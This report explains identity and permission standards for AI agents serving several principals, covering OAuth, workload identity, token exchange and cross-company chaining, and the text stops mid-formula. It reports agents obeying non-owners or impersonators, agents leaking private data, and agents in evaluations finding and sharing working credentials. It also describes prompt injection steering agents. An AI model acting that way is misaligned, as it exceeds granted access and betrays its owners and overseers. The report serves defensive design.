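# Permissions and Identity Standards for AI Agents That Act for Several Principals

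## What it means for an agent to act for several principals

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools until it has finished a task. When it reads a company's files or sends a message, it uses somebody's authority. Identity and permission standards are the shared technical rules that other systems use to establish whose authority it is and how far it extends. Those rules developed around the simple case of an application that serves one person. Agents now work in team chat channels, take instructions from several people and pass work on to other agents. Such an agent has several principals, meaning people, organisations or systems whose authority it uses or whose instructions it follows.

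*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, July 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. The agent program sends the model context such as the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and earlier results. The model returns text that selects a tool, which may be a database, a mail service or another agent. The program then calls the tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the process until the model's output or the program's own logic ends the task. So the model's output steers what the agent attempts, while ordinary software around the model makes the requests and can hold the credentials.

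### Identity, permission and untrusted text

Authentication is verifying an identity. Authorization is determining what the authenticated party may do. A credential is the evidence a party presents, such as a password, a certificate or a token. A trust domain is a set of systems that rely on one authority, typically a company's login service, to identify users and software. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent acting for a user requires two authentications. The software has to prove which program it is, and the user has to log in and express an intention to delegate.

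Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, a hazard that older software mostly lacked. An attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats them as commands. The attack works because instructions and material reach the model as one stream of text. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid giving the model access to the agent's credentials, since an attacker cannot extract a key from a model that never held it. That rule does not stop injected text from steering how the surrounding program uses the key. To address this, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, separate influence from authority. A retrieved document may supply figures for a report, but sending the report to a new recipient requires a grant, which is a principal's decision to give the agent certain permissions under stated conditions.

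### Three ways of having several principals

The most visible arrangement is several people instructing one agent at once. Language models handle this poorly, which *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes to training data in which every conversation has a single user. The usual message format also has only one user slot, so a developer who wants three people in a conversation writes their names into that slot as text, and the model has to use the text to tell them apart.

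Yang and colleagues write the agent's task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a), subject to a ∈ F.

Here Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user *i*, and wᵢ is the priority assigned to that user. F is the set of permitted actions. It excludes any action that serves a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior person, and any that reveals one user's private information to someone the policy does not authorise to see it. The weights and the policy come from outside the formula. Identity and permission standards deal with those outside inputs, including who the users really are and what belongs in F.

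The researchers tested 26 models on conflicts such as a chief executive halting development of a model while an engineer asks to continue it and post progress on a personal blog. Even when given the policy, leading models often failed to prioritize correctly, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. Newer models may well do better, but a name typed into a message still won't prove who sent it.

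Live agents have shown the same weakness. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and access to shared Discord chat servers. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to people posing as the owner. The agents had unrestricted access to their machines and the researchers were trying to break them, so the cases show that such failures happen but are weak evidence of how often. *Harness-MU* (2026), a formal treatment of one agent with many users, puts the check outside the conversation. Each sensitive item has a set of authorised users, and nothing in the agent's conversations changes that set. This rule is sound, but it assumes that somebody keeps the set correct.

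Authority can also reach an agent through a chain. A user gives a task to an agent, which hands part of it to a subagent, which may hand part of that to another. The server at the far end receives a request from a program its operators may never have heard of. South argues that the server needs verifiable evidence of the whole path back to the user, and that each link should narrow the authority it passes on, which is called attenuation. A subagent that only collects data should get a fraction of the access of the agent that engaged it. Both requirements are harder to meet when the chain crosses into another company's trust domain, because that company cannot see the original login or the infrastructure behind it.

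An agent can have several principals even when it has only one user, and this arrangement is the easiest to overlook. An employer, the deployer (the organisation that configures and runs the agent) and the owners of the data all limit what the user can have the agent do, though they may never communicate with it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It reads the records, perhaps sends them to an outside service for processing, passes the draft to another agent for review and delivers the result to a recipient. Each step needs its own permission, because the right to read a document does not include the right to transmit it, even if the user wants it sent.

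### One ordinary OAuth grant

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) specifies OAuth 2.0, the usual way to lend software some of a person's access. OAuth replaced the practice of sharing passwords. For example, a woman who wanted a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site would give the service her password. The service could then do anything on the site that she could, and she could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other service that relied on it.

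OAuth gives the printing service a separate, limited credential. In OAuth's terms, the woman is the resource owner (here, the user), the printing service is the client, and the photo site is the resource server. An authorization server that the photo site trusts issues the credential. The printing service's developer has already registered the service there and received a client identifier. The most common form of the exchange works as follows.

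1. The printing service sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with its client identifier and the scope it wants. A scope is a label for a class of permitted operations, for instance "read photos".
2. The authorization server authenticates the user and establishes whether she approves the request.
3. If she does, it sends her browser back to the printing service with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of at most ten minutes.
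4. The printing service sends the code directly to the authorization server and authenticates itself.
5. The authorization server checks the code and returns an access token, a credential with a particular scope and lifetime. It may add a refresh token, with which the client can later obtain new access tokens.
6. The printing service presents the access token to the photo site, which checks that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request.

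The printer never receives the user's password. It may also get less access than it requested, because the authorization server can narrow the scope as long as it tells the printer what scope it granted.

The OAuth flow is designed for one user, who logs in at step 2, and the token carries part of that person's access. If three people share an agent, each could complete the flow, leaving the agent with three tokens, but the procedure doesn't determine which token to use for a request that all three shaped. Some shared agents use a variant of OAuth that has no user, in which the client presents only its own credentials and acts on its own behalf.

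OAuth 2.0 also assumes that a client has registered before the protocol begins. Hardt does not rule out unregistered clients, but leaves them outside the specification. An agent that discovers a new service halfway through a task will probably not be registered there. Open self-registration avoids this problem but creates another that South considers serious, because it produces large numbers of clients with no link to any accountable developer or organisation.

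Finally, the user settles the permissions at the start. A client with a refresh token may request the original scope or a narrower one, but it has to go back to the user for anything more. This suits a printing service, whose developer knew in advance what access it would need. An agent, however, may learn which file it needs only after reading another one. Its developer can request broad access at the outset, which violates least privilege (the principle of giving a program only the access its task requires), or have the agent interrupt the user repeatedly, which trains her to click "approve" without reading.

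OAuth can still suit agents. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this flow for a user who delegates to an agent, and South judges that OAuth works well while the agent stays inside one trust domain and works synchronously with its user. Problems start when the agent crosses trust domains or works asynchronously.

### Acting as someone and acting for someone

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an extension of OAuth for swapping one token for another, draw a distinction on which much of the later work depends. Suppose program A calls a service on behalf of user B. Under impersonation, A's credential identifies B, and as far as the service can tell it is dealing with B. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the service can see that A is acting as B's representative. (How a token records both parties is a matter of particular data fields.)

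Impersonation and excessive access are separate problems, though they often occur together and people often confuse them. When an agent impersonates a user, the service can't tell which of them took an action, such as deleting a file. This is true even if the agent's token is narrow in scope, short-lived or valid for only one use.

The crudest way to let an agent act for others is to share credentials with it, as people have long shared passwords. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US government's standards institute, reports that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common. It warns that this leaves gaps in accountability, especially in fields such as finance where a party must not be able to deny a transaction afterwards. It proposes giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, with rights bound to the user or system that operates them.

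An agent can also act under its own accounts instead of a user's. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* explains that Claude Tag, an agent in the Slack chat service, does this in channels, where it uses accounts that an administrator has set up and its proposed code changes appear under its own name. It adds that in a direct message, the agent uses the individual's own connections, and its proposed code changes appear under that person's name. Salesforce makes a similar distinction. Its Service Agents run as a dedicated user no matter who invokes them, while its Employee Agents follow the permissions of the person who asks.

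*Agent identity in Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) argues for giving agents separate accounts in shared channels because, when several people steer an agent, no one person's permissions are right every time. Under this design, a channel member who cannot open a code repository may ask the agent to read it, if the administrator has given that channel access. Anthropic itself calls this unusual. The two parts of the definition of a principal then apply to different parties, because the organisation supplies the authority and whoever types in the channel supplies the instructions.

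### A shared agent with three colleagues and a supplier

For example, a company might put a shared agent in a chat channel with Ana (the finance chief), Ben (an engineer), and Cara (a contractor). The company has five resources, and the three people have different rights to read them.

| | Salaries | Budget | Roadmap | Code | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
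| Ben | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cara | no | no | yes | no | yes |

On Monday Cara asks the agent to draft a delivery plan from the roadmap and the minutes. Ben tells it to check the dates against the code, and Ana asks it to add the costs. The agent passes the scheduling of parts to a supplier's agent. The supplier runs its own login service and has no access to the company's. This task combines all three arrangements. Several people are giving instructions, authority is passing down a chain into another trust domain, and the company, which owns the data, has set limits that the three colleagues' instructions cannot override.

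An agent that acts for several principals raises four questions: which agent it is, whom it acts for, what it may do now, and what happens when a principal leaves. The supplier's server receives a request from a program that gives a name, but anyone can type a name. Cara began the task, Ben and Ana changed it, and the company runs the agent, so it isn't obvious whom the agent acts for. Ana's permissions would open the salaries file, but everyone in the channel reads the replies, and Ben's instruction needs code that neither Ana nor Cara may see. Cara's contract might also end on Wednesday, while the plan is half written and the supplier's agent is still working on a request that she set in motion.

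## Identifying the agent

The supplier's server needs a unique name for the company's shared agent, and evidence that the agent sent a request, before it can rely on that request. Server software had the same problem long before AI agents, because programs in a data centre constantly call one another with nobody present to enter a password. Engineers call such a running program a workload, and most current proposals treat an agent as a workload that uses a language model.

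SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used set of open specifications for naming workloads and giving them credentials. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is generalising the same model into internet standards. API Evangelist, a website that follows such standards, reports eight revisions of the group's architecture document since April 2024 and no published standard. According to IETF notes from July 2026, the group's draft on credentials had reached last call, the final round of review inside the group, and the editors of three other drafts were requesting last call for theirs.

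### From a name to a proof

The process starts with an identifier, such as a SPIFFE identifier, which consists of a trust domain and a path. The company might call its agent `spiffe://company.example/agents/planning-channel`, and only the company can assign names under `company.example`. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE identifier. They want it to stay the same for as long as the identity exists, because permission rules and logs refer to it. The agent may still hold several credentials, such as one for an older system that cannot read the usual formats.

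SPIFFE systems rely on the platform to confirm that a newly started program may use that identifier. A password would leave the same problem, since something would first have to deliver it to the right program. In a typical installation, a helper process runs on every machine. When the agent program requests an identity, the helper uses the operating system to look up which process is calling, which account it runs under and which software package it started from. If these details match a rule written by an administrator, the program gets the identifier.

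Kasselman and colleagues call this check posture assessment. They allow many kinds of evidence, from hardware measurements to the operator's own statements, and require none in particular, so two agents with equally valid credentials may have passed very different checks. The check covers only the program and the environment it runs in. An agent that runs approved code on an approved server will pass even if a malicious document has put instructions into the model's context.

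A program that passes the identity check gets a credential tied to a pair of cryptographic keys. The program keeps the private key. The credential contains the program's identifier, the matching public key and an expiry time, and the issuing service signs it. The credential is either an X.509 certificate or a token. The agent presents a certificate, the kind of document websites use to prove their identity to browsers, when it opens an encrypted connection. It sends a token, which is a short signed text, inside each request.

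| Credential | Where the agent presents it | Tied to a key? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509 certificate | While opening a connection | Yes | A proxy that ends the connection hides it from the service behind |
| SPIFFE's older token (JWT-SVID) | Inside each request | No | Anyone who copies it can use it until it expires |
| WIMSE's Workload Identity Token | Inside each request, with a signed proof | Yes | An attacker may try to replay a signed request |

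In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) compares a bearer token, which is not bound to a key, to cash, because whoever has it can use it. Key-bound tokens remove this weakness but are newer. According to IETF notes from a November 2025 WIMSE meeting, one participant said that companies already used the certificate format in production, while the token format seemed more experimental.

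Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders in which 46 percent still authenticated agents with shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret string that usually lasts until somebody replaces it. Kasselman and colleagues consider it unsuitable for agents because it does not identify who is using it and works for anyone who copies it. Agents can also find and share credentials by themselves. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that OpenAI agents, during cybersecurity evaluations, discovered working credentials for the AI company Hugging Face and shared access information with one another. The evaluation group METR found that around 700 agents took part in the attack.

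An agent with a key-bound credential has to prove that it holds the private key. If the credential is a certificate, the agent does this through mutual TLS, a version of the protocol behind secure web connections in which both ends present certificates and sign part of the opening exchange. This works well unless there is a proxy or load balancer between the agent and the service. The proxy ends the agent's connection and opens another, so the service receives the proxy's identity instead of the agent's.

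An agent that uses an identity token instead proves in each request that it holds the matching key. The agent program can create a Workload Proof Token, a small signed statement that names the intended recipient, expires quickly, has a unique number and includes a fingerprint of the identity token. A recipient that records these numbers can refuse a copy. Alternatively, the program can sign parts of the web request, including a fingerprint of its content, so that the recipient can detect any change made to the content in transit. In both cases the program around the model does the signing, so the agent can use a key every few seconds without breaking the rule that the model never has access to credentials.

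The program obtains a new credential before the old one expires, and SPIFFE supplies a new key each time. The issuing service can repeat its checks at every renewal. If someone has moved the agent to an unapproved machine, the renewal fails and the old credential soon expires.

Because keys are renewed often, a key cannot also serve as an agent's name. According to the IETF minutes of a September 2025 OAuth meeting, one participant described using a long-lived key in place of a client identifier, and another asked how that could work when the identity must last but the keys must change. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) forbids deriving an agent's identity from its key.

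### The layers of the IETF agent draft

Kasselman and colleagues arrange these steps into a conceptual stack called an Agent Identity Management System, which a company may build from one product or many. The layers, from the bottom up, are identifiers, credentials, the provisioning that issues and renews credentials, authentication, authorization, and monitoring, which can change an agent's permissions in response to its behaviour. Policy and compliance apply to every layer. The order matters because a rule that lets the planning agent read the roadmap is useless if another program can obtain that agent's credential.

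The draft assigns existing protocols to the layers and introduces no new ones. SPIFFE and WIMSE cover most of the lower half, and OAuth covers authorization. In IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the notes of a June meeting, Kasselman argues that AI is software and that too many people are inventing special protocols for it. Yaron Sheffer, who edits another WIMSE draft, supported the work but said that it felt like a shopping list of standards and left unclear where WIMSE ends and OAuth begins. In July, Brian Campbell, a co-author, suggested as a rule of thumb using WIMSE inside a trust domain and OAuth at its outer boundary.

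At the July meeting, one participant opposed adopting the draft because it ran different definitions together, and another asked whether an agent that has only an OAuth client identifier and a secret is a workload at all. This matters in practice because the SPIFFE procedure depends on a platform that can confirm the program's identity, and an agent installed on a personal laptop may have no such platform. The WIMSE working group nevertheless adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and, by 9 September 2026, had replaced the July text with a group document, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, according to the IETF's record. The group is now responsible for the document, but adoption does not make it a standard.

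### How an unknown agent introduces itself

Every service inside the company trusts the same issuer, but the supplier's systems do not. They need a way to find the company's public keys and decide whether to trust them. WIMSE's architecture does not cover this discovery step, so organisations arrange it privately. In July, two WIMSE participants presented a separate proposal for each trust domain to publish its details in a standard document.

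OAuth has an older method called dynamic client registration. An unknown client sends the authorization server its name and the addresses to which users' browsers should return after login, and the server replies with a new client identifier. This takes seconds, which suits an agent that finds a service halfway through a task, but it also causes the flood of unaccountable clients that South warned about. A program on ten thousand laptops can create ten thousand registrations, all of which the service has to store.

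The OAuth working group is developing an alternative, the client ID metadata document. The client's identifier is a web address, a practice that a participant quoted in IETF (2025) minutes dated to about twelve years earlier. The authorization server fetches the document at that address and reads the client's name, its return addresses and, if it has one, its public key. Every copy of the program uses the same address, so registrations do not accumulate, and whoever controls the domain is responsible for the document's contents. The method is weaker for software on personal devices because such software cannot keep a shared private key secret and an impostor may present the same address.

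Developers are likely to encounter both methods. Help Net Security's *Descope introduces dedicated identity infrastructure for AI agents and MCP ecosystems* (2026) lists them among the recommendations in the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, addresses businesses that host many agents. The person who creates an agent for a channel usually lacks the right to set up credentials at the services it will use, so nobody does this, and all of a customer's agents share one credential. Carleton proposes that the customer's administrator add the agent platform's issuer for that customer once to a list of approved issuers at the service's authorization server. The service then accepts any new agent the first time it appears with a statement signed by that issuer. Carleton forbids services to infer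 anything from the parts of an agent's identifier (a sample in the draft ends in `agent/7f3d9a2e`), so that permissions cannot come to depend on naming choices. The draft, from August 2026, is exploratory and has many blank sections. It covers only agents acting on their own behalf, and the signed statement is still a bearer credential.

Websites that have no login for agents need something simpler. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator of a crawler or agent publishes its public keys at its own domain and signs each web request. The site can then check that the request comes from the operator it names. Unsigned claims are easy to fake. According to DataDome figures reported by Biometric Update, spoofed agent identities passed on roughly 80 percent of the sites the security company tested. A valid signature identifies the operator, but not which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed.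 WIMSE also has a draft for signing web requests, but Sheffer told the July meeting that the two efforts were not aligned.

SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard that companies use to copy employee accounts from one system to another. A draft extension would add records for agents. Carleton treats these records as an optional inventory that lets a customer's administrators see which agents exist. A record doesn't prove anything about a particular request, so the agent still needs a credential.

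Decentralised identifiers are meant to avoid the need for a central issuer. Each one starts with `did:` and the name of a method, which software uses to look up a document containing the holder's public keys. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) defines an identifier of this kind for agents, `did:aip`, intended to work without centralised identity providers. Its June revision nevertheless has long sections on setting up a registry and validating registrations, so services would still have to decide which registry to trust. A supplier can use a key lookup to confirm that the same agent has returned, but not to find out whether the agent belongs to its customer.

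### One name for many running agents

An OAuth client identifier names a piece of software. McGuinness points out that an agent platform registers one identifier and then runs many agents under it at the same time, one for each user session, task or workflow. These agents all appear as a single client to the services they call. If one agent starts deleting files, the service's logs don't show which agent is responsible, so the service can only block all of them.

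SPIFFE alone does not remove the difficulty of identifying an agent. The WIMSE charter, reproduced in the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, defines a workload as a running instance of software, but operators commonly give identical copies of a service the same identifier because the copies are interchangeable. Running agents are not interchangeable, even when their code is identical, because one may have just read a salaries file that another has not.

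What it means to require exactly one identifier per agent therefore depends on what counts as one agent. Carleton gives an identifier to the assistant that a customer sets up for a channel or code repository, and it may last for months. McGuinness's July 2026 draft gives one to a particular session, task or runtime. An attesting authority, usually the agent platform itself, supplies the identifier for the running instance. The authorization server checks the identifier and puts it into the access token, which works only with a key that the instance holds.

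The IETF's OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the distinction between agent software and a single instance of it in a joint session at the November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants examined the assumptions behind OAuth client identifiers, and adds that people have often been imprecise about which they mean. Flanagan reports no agreement from the session, but thinks a service dealing with a subagent may not need every possible answer about its identity, since knowing which software sent a request does little to help the service decide whether to allow it. That is right for permissions, but to contain an agent that has gone wrong, the service needs to identify the instance, or at least the key it uses.

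Subagents make the choice harder. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from people behind the Kasselman draft, reports that most agent instances last seconds or minutes. Registering each one with every service beforehand could take longer than its work, so developers let subagents use their parent agent's credential. Karthik Rampalli, who presented a proposal on this at the July WIMSE meeting, said every request then appears to come from the parent.

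Jeff Lombardo, a co-author of the Kasselman draft, asked how subagents could share a credential that requires proof of a key. Key binding stops a subagent on another machine from using a copied credential. But several subagents inside one program can have their requests signed with the same key, and the service can't tell them apart. McGuinness proposes that a subagent needing its own access token present its own evidence, and that the new token record the parent. Finer identifiers also give services more information with which to track the people behind the agents.

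### When the agent changes and its name does not

An agent's capabilities can change while its level of trust stays the same. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry body, calls this identity drift, according to Biometric Update. Suppose the company replaces its shared agent's model, rewrites its standing instructions and connects it to a payment tool. The agent keeps its identifier, and its credential remains valid. The supplier's rules still apply to it, although they were written for the agent as it was before these changes.

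McGuinness partly handles a change of model. The attesting authority may state the agent's main model, and if that model changes, the authority must issue fresh evidence before the agent obtains further tokens under the scheme. Sending individual operations to other models does not count as a change. A token that the agent renews without fresh evidence still carries the old description. The scheme also has no field for the agent's instructions or list of tools, although changes to either can alter its behaviour as much as a new model would.

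The supplier also has to decide how far to believe the description. McGuinness distinguishes descriptions vouched for by the agent's own platform from those backed by evidence rooted in hardware or by an independent party's statement. A supplier that accepts the platform's word is relying on the platform's internal records. A company could issue a new identifier after every significant change to an agent, but then each permission rule and log entry that refers to the old identifier would need a link to the new one. Neither issuing a new identifier nor keeping the old one is clearly better, and under the drafts, whoever runs the system decides which changes are significant.

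### Agents that arrive as their users

An employer can assign identifiers to the agents it runs, but an airline or a bank cannot do this for the agents its customers bring. Many of these agents work through a web browser. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the agent collects the customer's password and one-time code and signs in, and the site records an ordinary human login. This is impersonation. The agent never presents an identity of its own, so the mechanisms above do not apply.

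Keeping the user's password from the model makes the password safer, but the website still receives the user's own login, so the login does not identify the agent. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* explains how the password manager 1Password keeps login details from Anthropic's Claude. The user approves the login with a fingerprint or face scan, and 1Password enters the details directly into the page.

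In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68 percent of IT and security professionals could not tell an AI's actions from a person's, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. Some companies have responded with bans. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026, JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts in October, and United Airlines said on 11 November that it would block unauthorised agents. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible. Bans work best against agents that identify themselves, which gives other agents a reason not to.

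Meta and the software company Sierra published draft 0.1 of a Personal Agent Protocol in October. A business that uses the protocol publishes the addresses meant for agents, verifies which agent is calling and issues a session that only that agent's key can use. Descope, which sells software for accepting such agents, identifies them through client ID metadata documents, so a shop can deal with an agent it has not dealt with before. The company that makes the agent still chooses the identifier and controls its keys, and the shop can accept or refuse that identity.

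## Recording on whose behalf an agent acts

A service may be able to identify the company's shared agent but not whose authority the agent is using. Access tokens can carry that information. Many are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), signed texts made up of named fields called claims. In the simplest arrangement, which Kasselman and colleagues describe, the `sub` claim (for "subject") identifies the user and `client_id` identifies the agent, and a service must consider both before it allows a request. This is enough for one person with one agent, but it provides no field for a subagent.

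### Users, agents and earlier agents in one token

In January 2020, the IETF published the token exchange extension by Jones and colleagues as RFC 8693. RFCs are the IETF's finished documents, whereas its drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them.

Suppose the shared agent handles Cara's request by delegating the scheduling to a subagent inside the company. The subagent has to read the roadmap, so it obtains a token in three steps.

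1. The subagent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Cara, and an actor token, which represents the subagent itself. It names the file service as the target and requests the scope `roadmap:read`.
2. The authorization server validates each token and decides, under its own policy, whether this subagent may act for Cara.
3. If so, it issues a new token that identifies both of them.

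The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "exp": 1796637600,
  "sub": "cara@company.example",
  "scope": "roadmap:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/scheduler",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/agents/planning-channel"
    }
  }
}
```

`iss` is the issuer, `aud` is the intended recipient, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The outer `act` (for "actor") identifies the subagent that presents the token. The `act` inside it identifies the shared agent, which was already the actor in the subject token. Each further hop adds another `act` around the existing ones, so the first agent in the chain is always the innermost.

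Another claim, `may_act`, names a party allowed to become the actor. If the `may_act` claim in Cara's original token identifies the shared agent, the authorization server can use it to refuse an exchange requested by another agent. According to IETF's *Batch Authorization Delegation* (2026), a draft on delegating several tasks at once, the claim determines only who may act. It would not confine the shared agent to the delivery plan.

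| Claim | What it records here | Who may base a decision on it |
|---|---|---|
| `sub`, `scope`, `aud`, `exp` | Cara, reading the roadmap, the file service, the expiry time | The file service |
| Outer `act` | The scheduling subagent | The file service |
| Nested `act` | The shared agent | Nobody, where access is concerned |
| `may_act` | An agent that may act for Cara | The authorization server, during an exchange |

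When a token contains nested actor claims, Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. If the company wants to refuse requests that have passed through an outside translation agent, the file service cannot apply that rule to the token while following the RFC. The authorization server has to apply it earlier, during the token exchange in which the translation agent asks to act.

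The history should be treated with caution because the service cannot check it. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the authorization server alone writes the `act` claim, without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated. The paper adds that `act` records who the agents were but not the limits at each hop. The RFC rules such limits out, since an expiry time inside `act` has no meaning. The token above therefore shows that the shared agent was involved, but not what it was allowed to do.

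RFC 8693 also leaves many decisions to whoever runs the authorization server, so a product can support the standard and never record an agent. The actor token is optional, and without one the result is impersonation, because the new token identifies only Cara. Even when an agent supplies both tokens, the server may decline to issue a token that names both parties.

Three drafts propose repairs. Liu and colleagues propose a new `delegation_chain` claim. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses and whether a recipient can verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one structure for `act` across several kinds of token and a way to state each actor's entity type. The first two drafts date from June 2026. McGuinness's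 version, from April, expired on 1 November. All three are individual drafts, which means that no IETF working group has adopted them.

### One subject and three people

The agent acts for three people on the delivery plan, but `sub` holds a single identifier. A JWT may list several recipients in `aud`, so one token can work at several services, but it has no equivalent list of users. Putting Ana and Ben into `act` would be wrong, because the token would identify them as acting for Cara, and a service would have to ignore either of them nested below the top layer.

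South wrote in October 2025 that no popular protocol supported shared agents. Drafts since then have concentrated on chains of agents, and none appears to let one token name several users. *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, since it lists several subjects in one token. In its example, a leading agent divides a request for health advice among three subagents, which collect the user's data, predict the user's health and write the advice. The sample token lists the three subagents as subjects, each with its own services and scopes, but has no claim for the user.

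The company could use one of several imperfect records:

- It could name whoever sent the latest message. That is simple, but if Ana writes last, a request that Cara began and Ben changed goes out as Ana's.
- It could obtain three tokens, one per person. Each would be accurate, but the services would see unrelated requests.
- It could make the channel itself the subject. The services would then learn which channel sent the request but not who spoke in it.
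- It could add a private claim that lists the participants. This works among services that the company controls, but an outside service has no reason to understand the claim.

Naming the channel and listing the participants separately in the token seems the least misleading choice, because it does not imply that one person authorised everything. However, no token format can settle how to combine three people's permissions, because that is a matter of policy.

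### Across the company boundary

The scheduling subagent can't use the token above with the supplier, because the supplier's server accepts only tokens from the supplier's own authorization server. The IETF's OAuth working group has two drafts for requests that cross from one organization's systems to another's, and one for requests passed between services within an organization. All three build on token exchange.

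| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Subject token, optional actor token | New token, usually for another service | RFC 8693, January 2020 |
| Identity chaining | A token from the first company | A signed grant, then an access token from the second company | Working-group draft 17, July 2026; in the RFC Editor's queue on 21 August |
| Identity assertion grant | Evidence of a user's login | A signed grant, then an access token for another application | Working-group draft 04, May 2026; expiry date 22 November |
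| Transaction Tokens | An incoming access token or similar evidence | A short-lived token for one transaction inside one trust domain | Working-group draft 11, July 2026; group consensus, awaiting a write-up on 21 August |

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman et al., 2026) describes a procedure with two exchanges. The subagent first gives its current token to the company's authorization server and names the supplier's authorization server as the target. It receives a JWT authorization grant, a signed statement addressed to the supplier's server that lasts 60 seconds in the draft's example. The subagent then presents the grant to the supplier's server, which checks the signature against the company's public key and issues its own access token. The company's internal token never leaves the company, and the supplier decides how much access to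 give. To reach a third company, the agent repeats the procedure at the next boundary.

The supplier must have the company's public key and must already have decided to accept grants signed with it. It must refuse the request if it cannot identify the subject, and Cara, a contractor, probably has no account with the supplier. The draft allows either authorization server to translate identifiers, so that `johndoe@a.example` becomes `doe.john@b.example`. The company could therefore replace Cara's identifier with that of the account it uses to buy parts. That would suit the supplier, whose contract is with the company, but the supplier's record would then not name Cara.

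Servers may also drop claims to protect privacy. In the draft's example, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not the type of account. Because the draft does not define a format for the transferred claims, the company and the supplier must agree whether `act` crosses the boundary and what it means there. The sample grant identifies a user but no agent.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with RFC 8693. Schwenkschuster and colleagues say that before a service decides whether to allow a request, it may want to know, among other things, which services the request has already passed through. Under the RFC, a service that receives this history as nested `act` claims must not use it in that decision.

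*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies the missing details for a narrower case, in which two applications already rely on the same login service. When a user signs in, the login service gives the application a signed statement of who she is, called an identity assertion. The application exchanges the assertion with the login service for a grant addressed to the other application's authorization server, which then issues an access token. The user sees no approval screen, because the organisation that runs the login service has decided which applications may connect.

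This grant must include a `client_id`, so it identifies the agent as well as the user. It can also include a second subject claim, `sub_id`, but that claim must identify the same user, so it cannot identify Ben. The shared agent could use this method to reach a project-tracking application, for example, that employees sign in to with their company accounts. It could not use the method at the supplier, which runs its own login service, unless the supplier also let the company's staff sign in with those accounts.

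Once the request is inside the supplier's systems, it may pass through a dozen small programs. If they hand one another the original access token, an attacker who finds it in a log file can reuse it for a different order. In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) have the first program exchange the access token for one that covers a single transaction. Their sample token authorises the purchase of 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes. The signature covers the purchase details, so a program further along can detect any change to the quantity. Services outside the trust domain may not accept the token, though Kasselman and colleagues note that a service can exchange it for an access token to call an outside service.

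A Transaction Token has one `sub` claim, for the principal of the transaction, and another claim for the program that requested the token, which is a gateway in the sample. Neither claim naturally fits an agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding `act` for the agent and keeping `sub` for the principal. This individual draft expired on 23 November 2026.

How far the subject can be trusted depends on the data used to set it. When a program starts a transaction on its own, such as on a timer, the draft lets it describe the subject in unsigned data. The token service authenticates the program, but it has only the program's claim and any rules it applies to establish that a nightly job runs for Ana.

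### Narrowing authority at each hop

Naming the parties does not limit what they can do. Write Pₙ for the set of operations that the agent at hop *n* may perform. Attenuation requires that

Pₙ ⊆ Pₙ₋₁ for every *n* ≥ 1,

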